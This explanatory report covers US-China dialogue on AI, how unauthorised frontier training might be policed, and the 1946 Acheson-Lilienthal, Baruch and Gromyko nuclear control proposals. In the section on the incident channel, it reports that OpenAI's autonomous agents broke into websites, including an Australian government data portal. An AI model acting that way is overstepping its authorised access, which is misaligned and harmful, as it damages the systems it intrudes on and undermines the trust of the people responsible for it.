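# US-China agreements on advanced AI and the role of law enforcement in stopping unauthorised development

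## What does it mean to police AI development?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build most of them. Some researchers and politicians want the two governments to agree on limits on developing these models. Someone would have to enforce those limits. Policing AI development means finding training or research that an agreement or a national law forbids, and stopping it.

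As of December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China makes any AI development unlawful. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments have begun a dialogue and are setting up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Caps on training, foreign inspectors in data centres and prosecutions for forbidden training runs exist only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, a model treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It is known as the MIRI draft because its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human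 survival.

Supporters of limits argue that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend once they are far more capable than people, and that failure could mean human extinction. Opponents expect limits to stifle a valuable industry. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". Even Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

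### Chips, data, training and inference

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. A computer, not a programmer, sets these numbers during a training run. It feeds the model a piece of data (mostly text, for a language model), compares the model's output with the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the model predicts well. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further, for instance to make the model follow instructions or solve harder problems.

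Inference means running a model that has already been trained. When a user asks a chatbot a question, the computer calculates an answer without changing the model's parameters. The MIRI draft likewise defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes post-training but not better prompting.

Analysts usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Chips perform these steps at different speeds, so analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

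Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. (They assume that the chips are busy half the time and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic behind the figure of 10^15.) DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would have taken the same 16 chips six years. A thousand chips would have finished in about five weeks if they shared the work perfectly. Developers who want a frontier model within a reasonable time therefore gather thousands of chips.

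### Why large training runs look easier to police than other software

Inspectors can find very little evidence of most software work, because a programmer needs only a laptop and finished code is free to copy. A large training run is easier to detect because it needs a building full of scarce hardware, with enough power and cooling to run it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares computing power with data, algorithms and talent on four properties that affect how well a government could control them. Only computing power scores highly on all four. On one of these, supply chain concentration, data scores low and algorithms and talent score in the middle. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how narrow the supply chain for AI chips is. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest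 circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory used alongside them. A coalition with access to these companies could follow most new chips from the factory to the data centre. However, Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already produces some notable AI chips. Outsiders could count those chips at the factory only with Chinese consent.

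Another advantage of computation is that a rule can set a numerical limit on it. Treaties have often used numbers because they leave less room for argument about what a word means. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use the size of the training run as a proxy.

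Governments also have reason to act during training rather than later. A trained model is a file, and once its developer has released the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not feasibly stop people from using the many models already in circulation. They also think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. An authority that wants to prevent a model from being created therefore has to find the training run before it ends, and may have weeks or months to do so.

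All this applies less to small runs than to large ones. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run that needs a thousand chips today would need fewer than forty of the same chips in three years. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the necessary hardware shrinks. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms to slow this trend, but such research is much closer to ordinary software work, so the argument from scarce hardware applies less to it.

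### Super intelligence and superintelligence

Reports about American and Chinese talks now contain two nearly identical terms with very different meanings. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the text of the order in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, SI covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which means machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. This would include a program that recommends films. The order also asks for a proposal for a new statutory definition, so the term's scope may change.

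Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans at all cognitive tasks, and most proposed bans aim to prevent it. The MIRI draft defines ASI by whether the system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that test to a half-trained model, so the draft presumes that AI development that breaks the training limits and lacks approval is an attempt to create ASI. If national law copied this presumption, a prosecutor would have to prove the size of the training run and the lack of approval, but not what the model could eventually do.

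The confusion has practical effects. After the September summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both names. The dialogue covers AI in general. Yet when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a dialogue on "SI", *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, glossed the abbreviation as "superintelligence", and a reader could easily conclude that the two countries were negotiating over ASI. Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the development of ASI in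 the researchers' sense, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, but it is a proposal and has no legal force.

### Two layers of obligation

A treaty between the United States and China would bind those states but not companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and prosecutors generally could not charge an engineer with violating it. Each government would also need a domestic law that forbids unauthorised AI development, gives an authority the power to investigate it and sets a penalty.

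Under the MIRI draft, each state promises not to conduct training above the limit and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. After the United States ratified it, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 that, together with Commerce Department regulations, applied the ban to private American firms. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol.

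Even a modest arrangement may depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, discussed the planned incident channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He argued that before either government could warn the other, both would need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

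Applying the second layer to limits on training would require a change in US policy. Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models, as Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reported. Congress could still create such a requirement. Until it does, the US would have no licensing system to back a promise to keep every company below a limit.

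A country can also have some of these layers without the others. A government might sign an agreement and never pass the law to implement it, or pass the law and fail to provide the staff to enforce it. It could also ban something at home without a treaty, though its rivals would then be free to carry on.

### Verification, law enforcement and force

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, through means such as satellites, data exchanges and inspectors. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms, the parties carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Arms inspectors enter with the host state's consent and report what they see, but they do not arrest anyone.

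Law enforcement means investigation, seizure, arrest and prosecution by a state's own authorities, under its own law, against people and companies. The authorities need legal grounds for a search and evidence that a court will accept. The use of force, by contrast, means that one state sabotages or attacks a facility in another without its consent. The MIRI draft begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and leaves room for states to escalate to other means of disrupting an ASI project.

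Sanctions and export controls (rules that require a licence to send listed goods abroad, in this case AI chips) do not fit neatly under any of these headings. They are national laws, and domestic prosecutors enforce them, but they are meant to change what happens in another country.

In practice, verification and law enforcement would support each other. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and domestic police to search for existing chips together, with foreign inspectors accompanying the domestic authorities when chips move to monitored sites. A raid on a secret cluster in Shenzhen could then reassure Washington that Beijing was complying. American satellite images might also help Chinese police find such a site, although Washington might be unwilling to reveal enough about its source for a Chinese court to use the evidence. Research on technical checks tends to leave out such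 problems. Koopmanschap and Barten, who sorted the measures in eight proposals, assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal and sovereignty obstacles.

### Three kinds of violator

Which of these instruments is of any use depends on who breaks the rule, and where.

The most familiar case is a private developer breaking the limit in its own country. Suppose a company in California trains a model above the limit and hides the run from the American government. If Congress had made such a run a crime, the FBI could investigate, a judge could issue a warrant, and the Justice Department could prosecute. In China, the police would investigate and the procuratorate would bring criminal charges. Scher and colleagues write that, on its own territory, a state can require owners to report clusters of chips, go through distributors' sales records, interview technicians who know how to build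 data centres, and send in law enforcement when it suspects concealment.

A private violator abroad is harder to reach. If the Californian company moved its chips to a third country, FBI agents could not search the building or arrest the staff without the host government's permission. The host's own police could, but they might have no offence to investigate if local law does not forbid the run. American prosecutors could perhaps charge the executives under a statute that applies abroad and request their extradition, but the host would have to agree. The Commerce Department could use export controls to cut off further chips, though this would not affect the chips already in the building.

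The last case is a government that runs the forbidden project itself or shelters the people who do. Local police cannot help, because they answer to the violator. Only other governments can act, through verification, diplomatic pressure, sanctions or, at the extreme, force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips into monitored sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search for chips. The difficulty is greatest when the suspect is the United States or China. Under the MIRI draft, those two states alone make up the first executive council, which can act only by consensus, so no higher authority could overrule either of them.

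A government may shelter an unauthorised developer simply by not acting, for example by declining to search a warehouse or refusing an extradition request. It can also warn the owner before a visit. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a government is protecting a company or has been deceived by it, but other parties should share evidence with the local police only if the government has been deceived. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request, could help to distinguish the two cases. It would not always do so, because a government that has kept the agreement may still turn inspectors away from a building that holds military secrets.

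## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of AI incidents. They have also twice agreed that people should stay in charge of certain military decisions. Their presidents reached these understandings at summits between November 2023 and November 2026. During this period, neither government promised the other that it would limit what its companies train.

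### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should hold formal talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A US National Security Council spokesperson, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the delegations had "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management". The Chinese government also reported an exchange of views on risks and governance, and repeated its position that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the talks stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials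 with technical experts.

Biden and Xi went further at their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's Foreign Ministry published the same point. Both texts are readouts, each government's own account of the meeting. Presidents can make political commitments this way, but a readout generally creates no obligation under international law, and a successor can drop the commitment without withdrawing from a treaty.

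The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries remain free to use AI for early warning, or to draw up the options that a president might have only minutes to consider. The presidents did not define human control, so a leader who approved a machine's recommendation without time to check it might still satisfy the wording. Scholars at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and would prefer the two sides to look for red lines both could accept.

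### Beijing, May 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, some American news outlets reported that the two countries were working on AI "guardrails". These reports drew on remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about talks that were still under way. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying that the United States would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". He doubted that the two countries would be having these talks if China were ahead in the technology.

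The official texts contain much less. The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists what China promised to buy, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year, and announces two new boards, one for trade and one for investment.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May, in reply to a question at his daily briefing, that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue about it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports his answer but gives no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue. Judging by these texts, the summit produced only an agreement to hold talks on AI.

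### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue developed during trade negotiations. On 21 September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed AI during their economic and trade talks. Bessent pressed for a communication channel at those meetings. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

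Each government published its own list of results after the visit, and neither list is a signed agreement. The White House issued a fact sheet late on 25 September, and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) the next day. The two texts nearly match on AI. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November 2026, while the Chinese text puts it in November.

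The two governments' accounts differ mainly over the name of the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and its own text refers to AI throughout. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty that banned something by name, because a court or an inspector would need to know what the two governments had agreed to ban.

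The two governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. On 28 September Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and again asked for a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

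### How the incident channel would work

Most details of the channel are still missing, and neither government has published a definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear how serious an event would have to be, or what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu suggests three possible incidents in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*: a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, and a market crash. Each would require different people. Intelligence officers might handle the theft of a model, for example, but would be little help to a finance ministry during a crash.

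Bessent is the most senior American official involved, and Vice Premier He Lifeng is his counterpart. According to Mint, the purpose of their earlier meetings was a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of threats. Neither government has named the office that would send or receive an alert, or announced that the channel is open. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each side needs institutions that can set risk thresholds, evaluate what models can do and have enough authority to sustain an agreement. It predicts that a mix of technical exchanges and political oversight will develop over at least one to two years.

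The case for a channel is still fairly strong. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online) broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

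If AI agents belonging to an American company broke into a Chinese power utility, Washington would send an alert only if the company noticed and told the US government, and the government decided that the event counted as an incident and was willing to admit it. An alert might persuade Beijing not to retaliate, but neither government has published any rule about what should happen next. As far as outsiders can tell, Washington would have no duty to make the company shut the agents down, keep the logs or let Chinese investigators see them. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover protocols for responding to critical threats, including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

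The two countries' armed forces have written rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and their officers review each year how well both sides have followed them. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the latest review took place in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. The AI channel has no published rules that officials could review in this way.

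### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. Comparing testing methods would address frontier AI more directly than any of their earlier commitments did. But Bessent was stating an expectation, and sharing methods would not oblige anyone to test a model or to hold back one that failed.

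Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese readout, the two sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) noted that the White House had not yet published its own account that day.

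Bessent announced the most specific result on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions he gave of it. The broadest was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

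These versions would permit different things. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break a rule covering every military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major operations. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the presidents used in Lima, because a person who only watches the screen is arguably involved. But Bessent's versions extend to conventional war, while the Lima understanding was limited to nuclear weapons.

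VOA reports that the understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The leaders could have put it in writing, since on the same day Trump, Xi and the Russian president Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The only source for the understanding is Bessent's account, which fits Xi's general remark about human control but goes well beyond it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

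Both governments had promised that the dialogue would meet in November, but it is unclear whether it did. On 10 November Bessent spoke of its work as still to come. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a conversation between the two presidents, and neither government seems to have announced a separate session for officials and technical experts by the end of the month.

### Official positions on slowing development

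At the November summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", and would work on them together. He would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump warned that AI "may be too super" and said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

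The statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies and expensive rules but would accept a modest arrangement with Xi. He would probably reject a cap on training, because investors value the leading AI companies largely for the more capable models they expect them to build. That day he also promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", neither of which suggests a slowdown. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody has said what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

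Bessent treats the safety talks and the race as separate. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC, and he argued that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a professor of trade at a university in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. If he is right, the United States would be reluctant to accept any limit that let China catch up.

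Chinese officials have publicly put more emphasis on safety, but they have not offered to slow down. In May Guo said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", treating development as a goal alongside safety. During the September visit, while some in the American industry were calling for a slower pace, Xi asked for AI to stay under human control. The results China published contain no limit on development. Guo's answer on 28 September was about dialogue and the United Nations. A government could support all of this and still build larger models as fast as its chips allowed.

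Some influential people in China want the talks to address the gravest dangers. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February, according to AI Safety China, a newsletter that follows the Chinese debate. The newsletter cautions that such views do not represent government policy.

In the United States, the demand for an outright halt comes from outside the administration. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She meant superintelligence in the researchers' sense, which neither president has proposed to ban.

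### What an enforceable agreement would need

Inspectors or police could enforce an agreement only if it prohibited something clearly enough for them to recognise a breach and included a way to check for one. It would also have to require each state to pass the necessary laws, and breaking it would have to carry consequences.

The commitments on weapons come closest to a prohibition. A leader who let a machine decide on its own to launch a nuclear missile would plainly break the Lima understanding, though less extreme cases would lead to arguments about what "control" or "involvement" means. None of the commitments restricts AI development. A company in either country could train a model a hundred times larger than any that exists, without asking anyone, and its government would not have broken any of them.

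Neither government has agreed to any verification. The military understandings would be hard to verify anyway, because a person's part in a decision depends on orders and software settings, which an army can change quickly and would not want to show a rival. A warning through the incident channel depends on each government's willingness to report on itself. The receiving government could compare the warning with its own intelligence but would have no right to visit the laboratory. A shared approach to testing models, if Bessent's exchange ever produced one, might be of some use to future inspectors, because they would need to agree on what to measure.

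Neither side has accepted a duty to legislate. Trump's "reasonable regulations" come closest, but he set no deadline, and his June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. The two countries' cooperation on drugs shows what domestic law makes possible. In China's September list of results, the item just before the AI dialogue concerns new psychoactive substances and the chemicals used to make drugs. Police in both countries had worked together on several cases and arrested dozens of suspects, which they could do because they had crimes to investigate. If an American agency told Chinese police about a large training run in Shenzhen today, they could not arrest anyone because of the run's size alone.

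The published texts set no penalty for breaking a commitment and name no body to decide whether someone has broken one. A government that felt cheated could cancel a summit or restrict trade, but the threat of these measures is weaker if the other side expects them even if it complies. The United States tightened its rules on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so China faces those restrictions whether or not it keeps its promises on AI.

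## How was unauthorised nuclear weapons work supposed to be stopped?

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and their talks raised many of the same questions that a ban on frontier AI development would. The American delegation wanted an international body to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and wanted punishment that no government could veto. The Soviet delegation wanted to prohibit the weapons first and have each state punish its own offenders. The talks failed. Governments later built a weaker system from national criminal laws, a treaty and international inspectors. It has worked better against smugglers than against states.

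### Why inspection alone would not work

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

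The consultants began with the idea most people had at the time, that nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. After seven weeks they concluded unanimously that such a system offered no prospect of security.

A simple ban on nuclear weapons would not have been enough, partly because peaceful and military nuclear work are largely the same. A reactor that produces heat for electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Under such a ban, a country could lawfully build almost everything it needed for a bomb, and other countries would have only its promise to stop there.

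Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. They could hardly look for a secret factory if they had never heard of the process it used, and an agency that did no research of its own would soon fall behind. Barnard and colleagues doubted it could recruit good people anyway. The work would be auditing and looking for bad faith, and they feared it would attract the sort of man who had signed up to enforce Prohibition.

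The scale of inspection was another problem. One estimate was that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. These foreigners would question people of every rank, keep track of scientists and perhaps students, and see industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. Sooner or later some official would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it.

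The consultants thought rivalry between nations mattered most. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start its own secret project. They believed that no police method could withstand this pressure as long as nations competed in work that they could easily turn to military use. They still considered inspection vital, but wanted to reduce what inspectors had to check.

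### An international owner

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 from it, and turning these into a weapon. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers and research with small reactors.

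Allowing only the Authority to mine uranium would have made violations much easier to recognise. If countries could mine it for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out what the owner intended to do with the ore. Under the Authority's monopoly, any other mine would be illegal whatever its purpose. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light", because other countries could react at once without waiting for evidence that someone was misusing the ore. The Authority would also have fewer staffing problems than a pure inspectorate, because good engineers would want to work there and would learn about new methods by using them.

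The plan relied on controlling uranium, the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with the help of a substantial amount of uranium, so whoever controlled uranium controlled every later step towards a bomb. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if people could extract atomic energy from clay or iron.

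They expected the system to provide time as well as clarity. Nations would have been left with power reactors, some of which would run on "denatured" fuel, mixed with substances that made it unsuitable for bombs. A government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. The Authority would keep the more dangerous plants and spread them around the world so that no country gained too much by seizing those on its territory.

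The consultants did not settle who would respond to a red light, or how. They expected nations to act, alone or together, but proposed no list of crimes and no penalties.

### Baruch's punishments

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but spoke of "managerial control or ownership", whereas the consultants had preferred ownership. He also insisted on punishment, which he placed "at the very heart" of the matter.

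He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

The last of these is closest to what an AI treaty would call unauthorised development. A person could have committed this offence without building a weapon or even wanting one. Baruch also suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

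Baruch's most controversial demand was to remove the veto in atomic matters. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members objects, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any penalty against itself. Baruch calculated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

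Without the veto, the Council could have lawfully condemned a great power, but somebody would still have had to enforce the decision. Baruch named no court or police force. According to an account from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, one term of a proposed treaty was that a grave violation might give other states the right to defend themselves. Against the Soviet Union, that would have meant war. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

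### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Five days later, the Soviet delegate responded with a short treaty. Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* would have banned making, storing and using atomic weapons. The parties would have had to destroy their existing weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty's entry into force.

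The Soviet draft described a violation as a most serious international crime against humanity. Its third article also required each state to pass laws within six months that set severe punishments for violators. Gromyko repeated this requirement two years later, in the debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The requirement made the draft closer to ordinary law enforcement than the American plan was, because every government would have to create an offence that its own police could investigate.

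The offence was narrow, however. The draft did not forbid mining uranium, enriching it or producing plutonium, so the police would have had grounds to act only in the last stage of a bomb project. The draft also relied on governments to prosecute their own weapons programmes. In 1946 the Soviet programme, for example, was run by Lavrentiy Beria, who had headed the secret police until a few months earlier.

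Gromyko's original draft did not provide for inspections. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946, he defended the principle of sovereignty, under which nations would punish violators within their own borders. He later denied that he wanted only national action. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that would inspect mines and plants periodically and carry out special inspections if it suspected a violation. The commission could only recommend punishment to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

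### Why the talks failed

The two governments disagreed mainly about which step should come first. Baruch offered that the United States would stop making bombs only once a system of control and punishment was working. Gromyko wanted to abolish the bombs first and regarded control as a supplement to abolition.

Each sequence favoured the side that proposed it. The American one would have left the United States as the only nuclear power while foreigners surveyed Soviet uranium deposits, whereas the Soviet one would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The American planners conceded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that any plan would probably end the American monopoly sooner, although they thought it would end anyway.

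Ownership was just as hard to agree on. Gromyko told the UN Security Council that Baruch's Authority would be an international trust controlled by American business. He answered the objection that countries might violate a simple prohibition by saying that this was true of any treaty, and countries still signed treaties. His answer was weaker for atomic bombs than for most subjects, because a single secret violation could decide a war.

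By the end of 1946 the Soviet representative had stopped taking part in discussions of the draft that became the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan, essentially the American one, by 40 votes to 6, but could not make the Soviet Union accept it. According to a United Nations record of the debate, a Swedish delegate pointed out that the Commission had never drafted a treaty. The only existing draft was the minority's, which consisted entirely of prohibitions.

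A better-drafted Baruch Plan might still have failed. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet scientists worked on a bomb throughout the negotiations and tested it in August 1949.

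### The laws and treaties that followed

While the diplomats argued, Congress created something like Baruch's Authority inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made a new federal commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of almost all the plants that could produce it. It became a crime for a private person to possess such material without permission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence, but unlicensed work remained a crime.

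The 1954 Act also instructs the FBI to investigate all suspected criminal violations. As amended, it provides up to ten years in prison for handling bomb material without authorisation, and up to life if the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecutors can therefore bring charges long before anybody has a bomb. The minimum sentence for making or possessing an atomic weapon is 25 years.

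Both Acts made secrecy the default. Information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their material is "restricted data" from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule can apply even to a private citizen who has never seen a government document, though its limits were disputed in court in 1979, when the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

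The main instrument between states is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under these safeguards, each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check them with measurements, seals and cameras. The inspectors look for signs that a "significant quantity" has gone missing, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

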